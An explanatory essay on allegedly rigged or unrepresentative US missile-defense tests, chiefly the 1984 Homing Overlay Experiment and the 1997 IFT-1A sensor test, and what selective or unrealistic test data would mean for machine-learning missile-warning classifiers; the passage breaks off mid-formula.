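# Rigged and unrepresentative missile-defense tests, and what they imply for the data behind AI missile warning

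## How missile defenses and warning systems use test data

A ballistic missile defense uses sensors and interceptors to try to destroy an attacking missile or its warhead before the warhead reaches its target. The United States has worked on such defenses since 1957 and has spent more than $400 billion on them in 2020 dollars, according to the American Physical Society study *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). No country has fired a nuclear-armed intercontinental missile at another, so most evidence of how well these defenses would work comes from staged tests and computer simulations.

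Since the 1990s, journalists, outside scientists and a former contractor engineer have alleged that some missile-defense tests were rigged, selectively reported or much easier than a real attack. These allegations matter beyond the weapon being tested because a test flight also records how warheads and decoys appear to a sensor, and engineers use such recordings to build software. That software could include a warning model, a machine-learning model that helps decide from sensor data whether someone has launched missiles, what type they are, and where they are heading.

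### From launch to reentry

A missile flying from North Korea to Boston would cover about 11,000 kilometers in about 40 minutes. Its engines burn as it climbs during the boost phase, which lasts three to five minutes for current missiles, according to the American Physical Society. *The Golden Dome Proposal* (Lamb, 2026), a seminar talk on the planned US missile shield, allows for as little as two. The exhaust plume is so bright in the infrared that satellites can detect it within about a minute of launch, and radars near the launching country may also detect the missile. The target is easy to identify at this stage because the missile has not yet released its payload or any decoys, as the National Research Council's *Making Sense of Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012) points out.

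Warning systems do much of their work in these first minutes. If they miss a launch, the defender loses time it cannot recover. A false alarm may be worse. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Countermeasures* (2000), a study by critics of the missile defense planned at the time, describes how a country that keeps its missiles ready to fire on warning could launch a real attack in response to a mistaken warning.

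The midcourse phase begins when the last engine stops and its plume disappears, and it lasts 20 to 30 minutes. The warhead coasts through space along with the spent final stage, scraps of insulation and anything else the missile has shed or deliberately released. Large ground radars track all these objects, and a few radars with finer resolution are used to try to pick out the warhead.

The Ground-based Midcourse Defense, the only system the United States has deployed to protect its mainland, attacks warheads in this phase. Its 44 interceptors stand in silos in Alaska and California. Each carries a kill vehicle about 1.4 meters long, which finds the warhead with a cooled infrared sensor and steers into it. Engineers call this method hit-to-kill because the collision does the damage, without an explosive charge. The objects come into the kill vehicle's view only about a minute before impact,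 and they appear as shapeless points of light until the last few seconds.

The terminal phase starts when the objects meet the atmosphere at an altitude of about 100 kilometers. It lasts less than a minute, and Lamb puts it at about 30 seconds.

### Why a balloon keeps pace with a warhead

Gravity accelerates heavy and light objects equally. What separates a cannonball from a balloon on Earth is air drag, and the size of the effect depends on a quantity called the ballistic coefficient:

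β = W / (C × A)

Here W is the object's weight, A its cross-sectional area and C a number that describes how its shape catches the air. The deceleration from drag is then

a = ρ × v² × g / (2β)

where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed and g the acceleration of gravity. In space ρ is practically zero, so the deceleration is zero whatever the value of β. A balloon and a nuclear warhead that leave the missile at the same velocity stay on the same path.

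In the atmosphere, how sharply an object slows depends on its ballistic coefficient (β). A decoy with a hundredth of the warhead's β slows a hundred times as sharply at the same height and speed, so radars can pick out the warhead by its motion alone. The American Physical Society estimates that drag separates light decoys from the warhead only in about the last ten seconds before the warhead explodes. By then, a kill vehicle that works above the atmosphere can no longer intercept it.

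Decoys can be light, so an attacker can carry many of them. The Union of Concerned Scientists analyzed a case in which ten missiles release a total of two warheads and 500 decoys against 250 interceptors. If the defense cannot tell the objects apart, it has a slightly less than even chance of hitting a given warhead and less than one chance in four of hitting both, even if every interceptor hits the object it aims at.

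The defense therefore needs discrimination, which means telling the warhead apart from decoys and debris. Because all the objects follow identical paths, the defense must rely on their signatures, the infrared or radar signals that a sensor records from each object. Objects with different temperatures, surfaces or shapes have different signatures, and a tumbling object flickers differently from one that spins steadily. To defeat discrimination, the attacker can build replicas of the warhead, or make every decoy slightly different so that the warhead doesn't stand out. It can also disguise the warhead, for instance by putting it inside a metal-coated balloon and releasing it among empty ones. Radar waves do not pass through the coating, and a small heater in each empty balloon can imitate the warhead's warmth.

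Whether a country with a young missile program could manage this is disputed, and the physics alone does not settle it. Mike Munn, chief scientist for missile defense at Lockheed in the 1980s, told government investigators that warheads and decoys probably do differ in the infrared, but that the defense may not fully understand the differences or be able to predict them. If he is right, a better sensor is not enough, because the defense also has to know beforehand what to look for.

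### Reference data and trained classifiers

That prior knowledge enters the software as reference data. *Missile Defense* (2002), a report by Congress's investigative arm, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), describes how this worked in one program. The infrared sensor produced an electrical current proportional to the energy it collected from each object and converted the current into numbers. Software then extracted features from the numbers, such as the rhythm at which an object brightens and dims, or the ratio of its brightness in two infrared bands, which gives a clue to its temperature. The software compared these features with those engineers had predicted for each kind of object and ranked the objects by how likely each was to be the warhead.

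Suppose, using invented numbers, that the reference data put a warhead's brightness at 10 units and a balloon's at 14, each with a typical spread of 1 unit in a bell-shaped distribution. A warhead that measures 11 fits the warhead entry about 55 times better than the balloon entry, so the method correctly puts it at the top of the list. But a balloon that inflates only partway and gives off less infrared than planned could also measure 11. The arithmetic would still be correct, but it would give the balloon the same score and wrongly rank it as a likely warhead, with no sign of doubt in the output.

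Engineers can't obtain an enemy's warhead and record it from every angle, so they compute much of their reference data. In IFT-1A, a 1997 test, a Boeing infrared sensor observed a mock warhead and decoys, with no attempt to intercept them. Boeing's subcontractor TRW, which developed the software for telling warheads from decoys, ran 1,000 simulations to predict the objects' features. Each prediction holds for a particular moment of the flight, since an object's appearance changes with the viewing angle and distance. A team of scientists who reviewed TRW's software for the Pentagon called it fragile because it was unlikely to work well if the signals differed much from the predictions.

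A machine-learning classifier does without a written list of expected features. Its developers collect recordings and attach a label to each, such as "warhead" or "balloon". A training procedure then adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, its parameters, so as to reduce the average error over the whole collection:

average error = (1/N) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

In this expression, N is the number of examples, xᵢ is one recording, yᵢ is its label, f(xᵢ) is the classifier's output, and the loss is a penalty that grows as the output gets worse. The formula has no term for an object that is missing from the collection. If every balloon in the collection happens to be brighter than every warhead, the rule "brighter means balloon" correctly separates the two in training, and the classifier may well learn it.

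An engineer can read a table of reference data and object to an entry, but a trained classifier spreads the equivalent information over thousands or millions of parameters, so a reviewer has to examine the training examples or try the classifier on new ones. The training examples also need correct labels. Test organizers know which object is the warhead because they built and released it, whereas outsiders can rarely check what each object in space was after another country launches a missile. Staged tests are therefore an unusually trustworthy source of labels, provided that the tests are sound.

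### What a flight test is for

The most familiar purpose of a flight test is to prove that a design works. In June 1984, an Army interceptor destroyed a mock warhead by collision for the first time, showing that hit-to-kill was possible. Misses can also provide useful data. According to The Eagle's *The Homing Overlay Experiment* (2007), an account by the historical office of the Army's missile-defense command, the experiment's three earlier flights provided 90 percent of the data it required, although none hit the target.

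A test can also collect signatures, which was one of the purposes of IFT-1A. Because the goal is to record data, a flight can succeed completely at this without an interception.

The remaining use of test data is to check simulations, and the current US system depends heavily on those checks. The program flew only 20 intercept tests in about 25 years, 11 of them successful, at a cost of $200 million to $300 million each. Safety rules also forbid a full rehearsal along the routes that enemy missiles would take. Simulations therefore have to cover the attacks that nobody can stage, and flight tests supply the measurements to check them. The American Physical Society found that the missile-defense agency developed the program's threat models internally, without validation by the Defense Intelligence Agency. A simulation can match every flight test and still be wrong about an attack that includes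 something no test did.

One flight can serve all of these purposes, but they favor different test conditions. It makes sense to keep everything else simple when testing whether a kill vehicle can steer into a target, but learning how warheads and decoys look calls for many objects, awkward angles and some surprises. The Union of Concerned Scientists made a related distinction between "technological readiness", which a hit on the test range can establish, and effectiveness against an enemy who has studied the system and adapted to it.

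### Who gains from a reported success

The contractor, the company that builds the hardware or software, has the most direct interest in the test results. In 1990 the Defense Department hired three companies to develop competing kill vehicles and planned to keep the best. Boeing lost to Raytheon, and when the department stopped funding Boeing's version in mid-2000, TRW's work on the software ended too. Officials told GAO that they had never meant the early sensor tests to decide the contract. Even so, a company competing for a contract has good reason to want its test to look good.

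The program office manages the weapon's development for the government. It pays the contractor and reads its reports first, so it is the natural check on exaggeration. But its superiors judge it by progress, and a failed test can cost it money and delay the program. A public failure also undermines one purpose of testing. The Missile Defense Agency, which runs the program today, says its tests show the international community that the United States can defeat missiles, which it believes makes those missiles less valuable to potential adversaries. The program office still has a reason to look for flaws, because any it ignores will probably reappear in a later test or in a war.

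The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the testing office) is inside the Pentagon but outside the program offices. It gains nothing when an interceptor hits its target, and it would be embarrassed if it endorsed a weapon that later failed. Its findings are sometimes favorable. In 2024 it reported that the midcourse system had demonstrated an ability to defend against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. Its influence is limited, though, and the American Physical Society notes that missile-defense programs have often gone ahead without the favorable evaluation that other weapons need.

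GAO answers to Congress, which has required it since 2002 to report every year on the Missile Defense Agency's progress. GAO has no stake in the weapons it reviews. If it has any bias, it may be toward criticism, since its job is to find problems. Outside scientists have less access than any of these bodies, and some oppose the system on principle. The Pentagon does not accept their findings as neutral. Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022) reported that the Missile Defense Agency disputed the conclusions of the American Physical Society study's first edition.

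### Four ways a test can mislead

People have called missile-defense tests "rigged" for quite different reasons, and each charge needs its own kind of proof.

Fabricated results are invented or altered, as when someone changes a recorded signal or reports a hit that did not happen. An investigator needs the original recordings to show that a result was fabricated.

A report of selected results can mislead even if every published number is true, because it may leave out, for example, the seconds of flight in which the software did badly. Engineers sometimes have sound reasons to discard data, such as when a sensor has not yet cooled to its working temperature, so a gap proves little by itself. To judge the omissions, a reviewer has to see the full record and know why each piece of data was left out.

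A test has unrepresentative conditions when it differs from real use in ways that affect the result. According to the American Physical Society, every successful intercept by the current midcourse system took place at a time of day, chosen by planners, when the sun lit the target brightly against a dark background. Such conditions can arise without anyone lying, and they can be sensible engineering in an early test. The hit becomes misleading when someone cites it as evidence of how the system would perform in a war. Reading the test plan is often enough to find the problem.

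Undisclosed help is assistance that an enemy would not provide and that the testers conceal, such as a radio beacon on the target that guides the interceptor in. A test is rigged in the strict sense if the help is strong enough that the test would appear to succeed whatever the system did. The paperwork may not mention the help, so investigators have to establish what equipment was on board and what it could do. Newspapers alleged that the 1984 intercept was rigged in this way. GAO investigators did find a beacon on the target, but concluded that it could not have guided the interceptor.

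## The Homing Overlay Experiment, 1983–1984

The Army began planning the Homing Overlay Experiment in 1976, seven years before President Ronald Reagan proposed the national missile shield that became the Strategic Defense Initiative. American interceptors of the time carried nuclear warheads because they could not steer accurately enough to destroy a target without them. The Army wanted to find out whether an interceptor with an onboard infrared sensor could locate a target, track it and guide itself into a collision. *Ballistic Missile Defense* (Spencer, Walter and colleagues, 1994), GAO's report on the experiment, says the target had to be representative of Soviet reentry vehicles, the shells that protect warheads as they reenter the atmosphere.

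### The four flights

The Army flew the experiment four times in 1983 and 1984. Each time, a missile carried a mock warhead from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California toward Kwajalein Atoll in the central Pacific. An interceptor took off from the atoll to meet the warhead more than 185 kilometers above the Earth.

The interceptor was 21.5 meters tall and weighed about 31 tonnes. Engineers used existing hardware where they could, building the rocket from the first two stages of a Minuteman I, an early American intercontinental missile (Parsch, 2003, *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*). The kill vehicle on top weighed about 1.2 tonnes.

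The crew at Kwajalein held the interceptor on the ground until radars had detected the target, a delay that The Eagle presents as a step toward realism. ALCOR, a radar on the atoll, tracked the target, and the interceptor took off about 20 minutes into the target's flight. Once the interceptor was above the atmosphere, its computer predicted the target's position and pointed the sensor there. The sensor worked at long infrared wavelengths, where objects near room temperature glow most strongly, and it needed deep cooling so that its own heat would not swamp the faint signal. When the sensor detected an object, the computer assessed everything in view to identify the real target, refined its estimate of the target's path and steered the interceptor toward it.

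Just before impact, the kill vehicle unfolded a four-meter net of spokes to widen its striking area. It needed the extra width because it and the target approached each other at more than 6.4 kilometers per second, closing four meters in about six ten-thousandths of a second.

The speed also made an explosive charge unnecessary. The kinetic energy of a mass m moving at speed v is ½mv², so each kilogram of the kill vehicle reached the target with

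½ × (6,400 m/s)² ≈ 20 million joules

This is about five times the energy that a kilogram of TNT releases.

The interceptor missed on its first three flights before hitting its target on June 10, 1984. "We tried to hit a bullet with a bullet and it worked," said Amoretta Hoeber, a senior Army official. Radar and optical sensors on Kwajalein recorded the target's destruction, as did an instrumented aircraft. According to Time, the remaining pieces of the warhead were less than an inch across.

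After three failures, the missile-defense program needed a success from this flight to keep its funding, according to Stars and Stripes' *Star wars tests allegedly rigged to deceive soviets* (1994). The administration then presented the intercept as the first proof that Reagan's shield was feasible.

### The allegation of August 1993

Nine years later, the New York Times reported that project officials had faked the hit, citing four unnamed former Reagan administration officials. One of them, a scientist on the project, said that another failure would have cost the program hundreds of millions of dollars in congressional funding. *Star Wars 'fake' fooled the world* (Reeves, 1993) quotes him as saying, "We put a beacon with a certain frequency on the target vehicle." He added that the interceptor had carried a receiver.

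If he was right, the test was rigged in the strict sense. A receiver with suitable antennas can find the direction of a radio signal, and a steering computer can turn the interceptor toward its source. The interceptor could then have hit the target even if its infrared sensor had failed completely, and the flight would have provided no evidence about the technology it was supposed to demonstrate.

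The officials also described a wider program to feed the Soviet Union false information about the missile shield so that Moscow would waste money on countermeasures. They said that Caspar Weinberger, then defense secretary, had approved it, and that some of the false information also reached Congress in closed briefings and helped win more money for the program. One military officer said of the deception program, "It wasn't designed to deceive Congress," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on 'Star Wars,' Paper Says* (1993).

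The story changed slightly as other newspapers repeated it. Usborne (1993), in *Reagan's great lie in the sky*, wrote that both missiles had carried beacons. A beacon only transmits, so two beacons without a receiver could not have brought the missiles together.

Former officials replied within days, focusing on the missing receiver. William Inglis, the civilian test director, confirmed that the missiles had carried beacons but said that these only helped ground stations track the flights safely. Frank Gaffney, who had served in Reagan's Defense Department, said that the interceptor had no receiver and that the beacon's signals were in any case too weak and of the wrong type to guide it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Hasty Judgment on Star Wars Test* (1993), which collected several of these replies, also quoted Daniel Graham, a retired general and former head of the Defense Intelligence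 Agency. Graham argued that homing on a radio signal would have required a different guidance system, which would have had to work perfectly on its first flight. Lockheed, the contractor, would also have had to tell many of its engineers about the deception.

None of these men was neutral. Graham ran an organization that campaigned for missile defense, and Inglis was defending his own test. But Graham's argument doesn't depend on his honesty, because anyone with access to the interceptor's design records could check whether it had a radio guidance system. John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists, a longtime critic of the program, replied that a small core of engineers could have fitted the beacons with few others knowing. That is plausible for a beacon, which is self-contained, but harder to believe of a receiver connected to the steering computer, because the engineers who wrote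 and tested the guidance software would probably have noticed it.

Aviation Week (1993) reported on August 30 that Army officials strenuously rejected the charge of rigging but acknowledged that people could have misinterpreted some of what they had done.

Defense Secretary Les Aspin ordered an internal Pentagon inquiry in 1993. On September 9, about three weeks after the story appeared, he announced that the Pentagon's report on the 1984 test had been accurate, according to *Report on 1984 Strategic Test Results Called Accurate*. Senator David Pryor of Arkansas, who had called the affair "pure, out-and-out deception", asked GAO to investigate for Congress.

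### A charge to turn a near miss into a hit

In findings published in July 1994, GAO confirmed that the Defense Department had planned to deceive the Soviet Union about American missile defenses, but in different tests and by different means than newspapers had reported. The plan covered the first two flights, in 1983. GAO wrote in its summary that the Army "tried to rig the first two of four tests".

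Under the plan, the target carried an explosive charge and a sensor to set it off if the interceptor passed close by without hitting. The target would then burst apart at about the right moment, and the Soviet Union would conclude that the United States could hit a warhead in space. According to Stars and Stripes, which carried a news agency's account of the report, the planners also hoped to influence arms control negotiations and Soviet spending on countermeasures.

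The trick could work only if the kill vehicle missed by a small distance. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a Soviet radar could not separate two objects less than 50 meters apart. If the kill vehicle passed 30 meters from the target and the charge went off at that moment, the radar would show two tracks merging and then a cloud of fragments. If the kill vehicle passed five kilometers away, the radar would show the target exploding with nothing near it. Even the close pass would have left evidence of a miss, because the kill vehicle would have flown on in one piece.

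The interceptor missed by too much for the deception to work. An explosive on the target could not help the interceptor steer, so the plan did not affect the system's performance either. GAO concluded that the plan did not affect the outcome of the two tests.

Stars and Stripes reported that the Army gave up the plan in 1984, after the interceptor had missed too widely on all three early flights. According to GAO's summary, however, the department dropped it before the third flight. GAO's summary is the better source, because the newspaper was relaying the New York Times's version of the report. On either account, the plan was over before June 1984. Some of the hardware stayed on the target afterward, but GAO found that it did not interfere with the interceptor's normal performance.

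Congress received no report of a false hit in 1983, perhaps more because the interceptor's aim was poor than because anyone showed restraint. A success staged in public to deceive Moscow is likely to deceive Washington too, unless someone tells Washington the truth in private. The Defense Department never told Congress about the plan. If the interceptor had come close in either test, most members would probably have believed that it had hit.

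### Whether the fourth interceptor really hit

GAO had to determine whether the vehicles had collided on June 10, 1984, and what had guided the interceptor. It could not take the collision for granted, because hardware remained from the abandoned deception plan, which would also have made the target explode.

It concluded that the interceptor and target had collided as the Army reported, and that the collision, not an explosive charge, had destroyed the target. Elsewhere in its summary, it a little more cautiously calls the test data "consistent with" a collision. This is a weaker claim, because data can be consistent with more than one explanation. But a faked hit would have had to produce the right readings on the radars, the optical sensors and the aircraft's instruments at once, and the kill vehicle would have had to disappear along with the target. A charge on the target could have broken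 up the target, but it could not have destroyed an interceptor passing at a distance.

GAO found that the interceptor's infrared sensor, not a homing beacon on the target, had guided its final maneuvers. This contradicts the central claim of the 1993 New York Times story, in which officials alleged that the interceptor had homed on the beacon. The finding does not rule out that a beacon helped earlier in the flight. By making the target easier for ground radars to track, a beacon could in principle give an interceptor a better idea of where to look before its own sensor takes over. Critics raised that issue about later tests, but it was not what the officials alleged in 1993.

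GAO worked from records about ten years old, most of which must have come from the Army and its contractors. GAO's findings make it less likely that the Army doctored these files, even though it had been willing to fake a hit to deceive Moscow. GAO found the deception plan, the leftover hardware and an undisclosed change to the target, and an office cleaning up its records would probably have removed evidence of those first.

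If nobody rigged the test, it is odd that a scientist on the project said "We rigged the test." He may have lied, or he may have been mistaken. By 1984 the program had planned a deception, some of the equipment for it was on the target, and the target carried a beacon. Someone who knew a little about each of these could have combined them into a story about a rigged hit. No investigator has established that this happened.

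### A target that was easier to see

GAO's most serious finding about the fourth flight was that the Army had made the target more visible in infrared so that the interceptor's sensor would be more likely to detect it. This was undisclosed help, but much weaker than a homing beacon would have given.

The value of this help follows from how infrared light spreads. The signal that reaches a sensor falls with the square of the distance:

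E = I / R²

Here I is the target's brightness in the infrared, R its distance and E the strength of the signal at the sensor. If the sensor needs at least a strength E_min to notice anything, the greatest distance at which it can detect the target is

R_max = √(I / E_min)

Doubling the target's brightness therefore lengthens the detection range by about 41 percent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the sensor could detect an ordinary target at 500 kilometers. At a closing speed of 6.4 kilometers per second, the interceptor would have 78 seconds before impact to correct a poor estimate of the target's path. A target twice as bright would give it about 110 seconds.

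A target's infrared brightness is easy to increase. More infrared reaches the sensor if the target turns a larger surface toward it. The target's total output also rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so warming it from 27 to 57 degrees Celsius adds about 46 percent. GAO's summary gives no figure for the increase in the 1984 test, which makes it difficult to judge how much the enhancement contributed to the hit.

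GAO considered the enhancement reasonable because the engineers were uncertain how well the sensor would perform. There is a good engineering argument for making detection easier in order to test the steering. The Army had one flight left, and if the sensor had failed to detect the target, the engineers would have learned almost nothing about whether the kill vehicle could steer into it, which nobody had done before.

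But the Army had also set out to show that an interceptor could locate a target representative of Soviet reentry vehicles, and the Soviets would not have made their warheads brighter. Hitting a brighter target did not show whether the sensor would have found an ordinary one in time.

The enhancement also fits poorly with press descriptions of the sensor. Time and Usborne both wrote that it could detect the heat of a human body from 1,000 miles away. A reentry vehicle is roughly as large as a person and can be about as warm, so a sensor that good should have seen an ordinary target with minutes to spare. The description may have been accurate, but sensitivity in a laboratory does not guarantee performance in flight, and the people preparing the fourth flight evidently did not want to rely on that sensitivity.

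It also weakens one argument defenders made in 1993. The Christian Science Monitor's article pointed out that the interceptor missed three times and then hit with virtually the same setup, which seemed to make a trick unlikely. According to Stars and Stripes, however, the measures to improve the odds were taken for the fourth flight. By that account, the target was more visible on the fourth flight, even though the beacon may well have been the same on all of them.

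### What Congress did not know

The Defense Department did not tell Congress about the deception plan or the brighter target. GAO still concluded that the Army and the department had not misrepresented the experiment's performance, and it found no evidence that they had deceived Congress about whether the technology was feasible.

These findings are compatible if "misrepresent" means to make a false statement. The department truthfully said that an interceptor had used its own infrared sensor to find and collide with a mock warhead in space. The brighter target did not steer the kill vehicle, and if the guidance had failed, the radars would have shown that the test failed. By this standard, GAO was right to say that the test was not rigged.

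Senator Pryor told the New York Times that he remained convinced the enhancements were part of a pattern of deception. In his view, a true report can still mislead if it omits something that would have changed how the reader understood the result. According to Stars and Stripes, GAO described the efforts to improve the odds as secretive but not deceptive. The two disagree about whether that distinction holds when the reader is a legislature deciding how much to spend.

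The 1984 hit showed that a collision in space was possible. But the Army had made the target easier to find, and members of Congress needed to know that to judge whether the United States was close to stopping Soviet warheads. Because the administration presented the flight as proof that Reagan's shield could work, omitting that fact was misleading, even if no single statement about the flight was false.

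The silence about the deception plan kept Congress from learning that the people reporting the 1984 result had been prepared, a year earlier, to stage one. Congress needed to know this to decide how far to trust their reports, even though the plan did not affect the 1984 result and was not needed to judge the technology. In a 1993 letter, Pryor warned Aspin that if the allegations were true, confidence in the Pentagon's test results "would be non-existent". The main allegation turned out to be false, but Congress still had reason to be less trusting than before.

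### Two versions that outlived the investigation

Much of the commentary on the affair appeared before GAO had finished its work. In September 1993, The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan's Strategic Deception Initiative* treated the rigging of the test as a fact that had not surprised the public. *SDI*, a 1993 article in Arms Control Today, also described the 1984 intercept as rigged, part of a secret plan to mislead the Soviet Union.

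This popular version is wrong about the 1984 flight. The deception plan applied to the first two tests and relied on an explosive charge. The beacon was part of the ordinary tracking equipment, and the fourth interceptor found its target with its own sensor and hit it. The claim that a faked hit pushed Moscow into ruinous spending fails for the same reason, since the only convincing hit was real, and it came in a test without the charge. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, did say a Russian politician told him that American policy had hastened the Soviet collapse by about five years. But McFarlane had asked about American security policy and the missile-defense program as a whole, so the remark is not evidence about a single test.

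The popular version is right that the Pentagon had a deception program, despite some official denials. Weinberger called the idea "quite absurd" in 1993, but GAO found that the program had existed while he was defense secretary. GAO's findings do not settle whether he personally approved it. They also partly vindicate his accusers, because information was kept from Congress, though it did not concern a homing beacon.

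The Army's own history errs in the opposite direction. The Eagle's 2007 account mentions neither the deception plan nor the brighter target. It complains that the press largely ignored GAO's conclusions, although the New York Times reported them in July 1994 and a news agency distributed the story. It also attributes to GAO's report the statements that the experiment "was not rigged" and that a beacon of this kind could not have rigged it.

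Those words do not appear in GAO's summary, which makes the narrower claim that the beacon did not guide the interceptor. The quoted sentence also begins "Our conclusion then, was", which sounds more like a press conference than a written report. The Eagle says that Aspin authorized the investigation and that Brad Hathaway of GAO led it, whereas GAO states that it acted at the request of Congress. The Army's historians may have confused two inquiries and credited GAO with a statement from the Pentagon's review of September 1993. Aspin announced much the same conclusion that month, but it is unclear who first said the words.

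## The 1997 sensor test and the claim that software could pick out the warhead

Unlike the disputed 1984 collision, which radars and an aircraft recorded as it happened, the disputed result of IFT-1A was a list that TRW's software compiled on the ground weeks after the flight. The list ranked the objects in a recording by how likely each was to be the warhead, and TRW reported that the mock warhead came first. Most of the argument about the test concerns the choices that engineers at Boeing and TRW made at almost every step between the sensor and the list.

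### From the recording to the ranking

On June 24, 1997, a test missile released nine objects in space: a mock warhead, three lightweight replicas and five balloons of different sizes. The platform that had carried them was a tenth object. Boeing's sensor flew past them on another rocket. Boeing had designed it for an agile kill vehicle, but in this test it rode on a much heavier launch vehicle.

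Theodore Postol, an MIT professor who became the test's best-known critic, later reconstructed the sensor's approach in *A Summary of Technical Findings that Result from the Cooling System Failure* (2002). He put the sensor 460 kilometers from the objects when it began recording, 1,720 seconds after launch. It passed them about 63 seconds later, which implies a closing speed of about 7.3 kilometers per second. Boeing reported collecting signals for about 54 seconds.

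The sensor sent its readings to a recorder on the ground, and Boeing then processed them further. In a real interception, the kill vehicle's own computer would have to do that processing.

The next step was tracking, which means identifying the point of light that represents the same object in each frame of the recording. This has to be done before anyone can study how that object brightens and dims. TRW was developing software for this, but it did not work yet, so a Boeing engineer tracked the objects by hand and Boeing passed the tracked signals to TRW.

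TRW ran them through a test-bed version of its discrimination software, which GAO said was almost identical to the version meant for the kill vehicle. The software matched each object's features to the reference data and produced the ranking.

Much of this was improvised because program officials decided just before the flight to assess the software in this test. They thought it was an excellent opportunity, although the tools for processing the recording did not exist yet.

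Tracking by hand was a reasonable way to get an early answer, but it meant the software did not have to solve a difficult part of the problem. Large numbers of false alarms can overwhelm an automatic tracker, and this sensor produced a great many.

### A warm and noisy sensor

The cooling system did not bring the detectors down to their intended temperature. Boeing told GAO that they ran 20 to 30 percent above it. Postol gives the intended temperature as about 12 kelvin, or 12 degrees above absolute zero, and the actual one as 14 to 15. Warmer detectors produce more noise, which is random variation in the signal unrelated to the objects. Experts at Utah State University, whom GAO hired to study the sensor, blamed an obstruction in the flow of cooling gas and considered the design sound.

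The power supply was also noisy, and the sensor often registered the electrical noise as objects. It produced more than 200 times as many of these false alarms as Boeing's limit allowed.

Boeing's engineers knew about both faults before the launch, though the power supply turned out worse than they expected. Because of the faults, Boeing decided in advance not to judge the sensor by most of the requirements it had set.

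Boeing's software for removing background noise relied on the quick movements of a kill vehicle. The heavy launch vehicle turned slowly, which sometimes caused the software to remove an object's entire signal along with the noise.

The experts differ enormously on how much damage the warmth did. The Utah State team calculated that it shortened the distance at which the sensor could detect objects by about 7 percent. Postol calculated that the distance fell from 460 kilometers to 90 or less. A short formula puts the two figures on the same footing. Since an object's signal weakens with the square of its distance, a sensor whose noise is n times the design value can detect the object only out to

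R = R_design / √n

A loss of 7 percent corresponds to about 16 percent more noise than the design allowed. Postol's estimate, a range he took from the limited data available, corresponds to 25 to 40 times as much. Part of the gap may arise because the Utah State figure isolates the effect of temperature, whereas the noise in the recording would also include the power supply's contribution.

Boeing's figures do not settle the matter. The company claimed to have detected the objects at 107 percent of the distance it had specified, but in a revised report it put the detection distance at only about two-thirds of the "nominal" distance. Its engineers explained that the nominal distance, which a sensor working as designed would achieve, is much greater than the specified one. Neither Boeing nor TRW could show GAO a document giving the nominal distance. If the explanation is right, the formula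 implies that the sensor's noise was a little over twice the design level.

Telling objects apart depends more on accurate measurement than on detection range. Boeing had calibrated the sensor before the flight, but not at the temperatures it reached in space, so the sensor viewed a star of known brightness to provide a correction. The correction worked in only one of the sensor's two infrared bands. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which does research for the Pentagon, also found large errors in the sensor's measurements.

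Postol illustrates how this could affect the ranking. If the sensor reads every object as too bright, each may match the reference entry for a brighter kind of object, and the software will misidentify it. Comparing the two bands does not solve the problem. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an object gives off 10 units in one band and 20 in the other, a ratio of 0.50. If the second band reads 20 percent too high, the measured ratio drops to 0.42, which could be the correct value for an object at a different temperature.

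The Utah State team did not examine discrimination, so its fairly mild verdict on the detection range does not show whether the measurements were good enough to identify the warhead.

### One-third of the signals

TRW based its claim of success on about one-third of the signals the sensor had collected. The contractors first acknowledged this in writing on April 1, 1998, more than seven months after making the claim.

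Postol gives the exact times in *Technical Discussion of the Misinterpreted Results of the IFT-1A Experiment*, which he sent to the White House in May 2000. By his account, the contractors' analysis covered 1,724 to 1,775 seconds after launch in their report of August 13, 1997, and 1,751 to 1,768 seconds in their report of August 22. The second window lasts 17 seconds, close to a third of the 54 seconds that Boeing recorded.

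The sources conflict on how much data the first of these reports used. According to GAO, both August reports used about one-third of the signals. But the team that reviewed the software for the Pentagon found that the August 22 analysis covered a shorter period than the earlier one, which agrees with Postol's times. The team found TRW's explanation for the difference reasonable.

Most of the omitted signals came from early in the flight, when the sensor's temperature was fluctuating and signals kept dropping out. TRW had designed its software to abandon an object if no new data arrived for a certain time, so these interruptions would have made it drop every object and start again. Boeing therefore concentrated on the period after the temperature had settled. TRW also said that its test-bed software could not process the full recording.

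TRW had also written software to fill gaps in a signal with expected values, but it did not work as designed. TRW said the replacement values were too conservative and matched the reference data poorly. Even if the software had worked, its results would have needed caution, because values filled in from predictions tend to agree with predictions.

TRW officials told GAO that a more complete version of the software began working shortly before August 22, and that it also chose the mock warhead when they ran it on a larger set of signals. GAO found no such analysis in the August 22 report. The April 1998 addendum covers a few more seconds near the end of the flight but none from the beginning.

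An invented example shows why the choice of window matters. An analyst divides a flight into six equal time blocks and scores how closely two objects resemble a warhead in each:

| Invented scores | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Block 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warhead | 5 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 36 |
| Decoy | 6 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 38 |

Over the whole flight, the decoy scores higher than the warhead, 38 to 36, but the warhead leads 17 to 10 in blocks three and four, which make up a third of the flight. An analyst could reverse the result by reporting only those two blocks, without changing any scores.

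Now suppose that the sensor's temperature settled at the start of block three. This is a fair reason to discard the first two blocks, because it has nothing to do with which object is ahead. Over the remaining four blocks, the warhead wins by only 27 to 25. Discarding blocks five and six as well makes the win decisive, but the early temperature problem doesn't justify that cut. The analyst needs a separate reason for it, preferably one chosen before seeing the scores.

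It is unclear whether the contractors chose their window that way. If Postol's times are right, TRW had produced a ranking for the longer period before it reported one for the shorter period.

### The decoy that moved up the list

The omitted seconds at the end of the flight are the most contested part of the recording. Nira Schwartz, a former TRW engineer who was suing the company, alleged that TRW left them out because the software was choosing a decoy. The Pentagon's review team said that TRW stopped when objects began to leave the sensor's field of view. GAO found that the omission began several seconds too early for that to be the reason.

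Boeing gave a different reason. It said that the objects had begun to streak across the image because the sensor was flying past them, which would not happen to a kill vehicle heading straight for its target. The geometry supports this. An object drifts across the sensor's view at an angular speed of roughly

ω = v × d / R²

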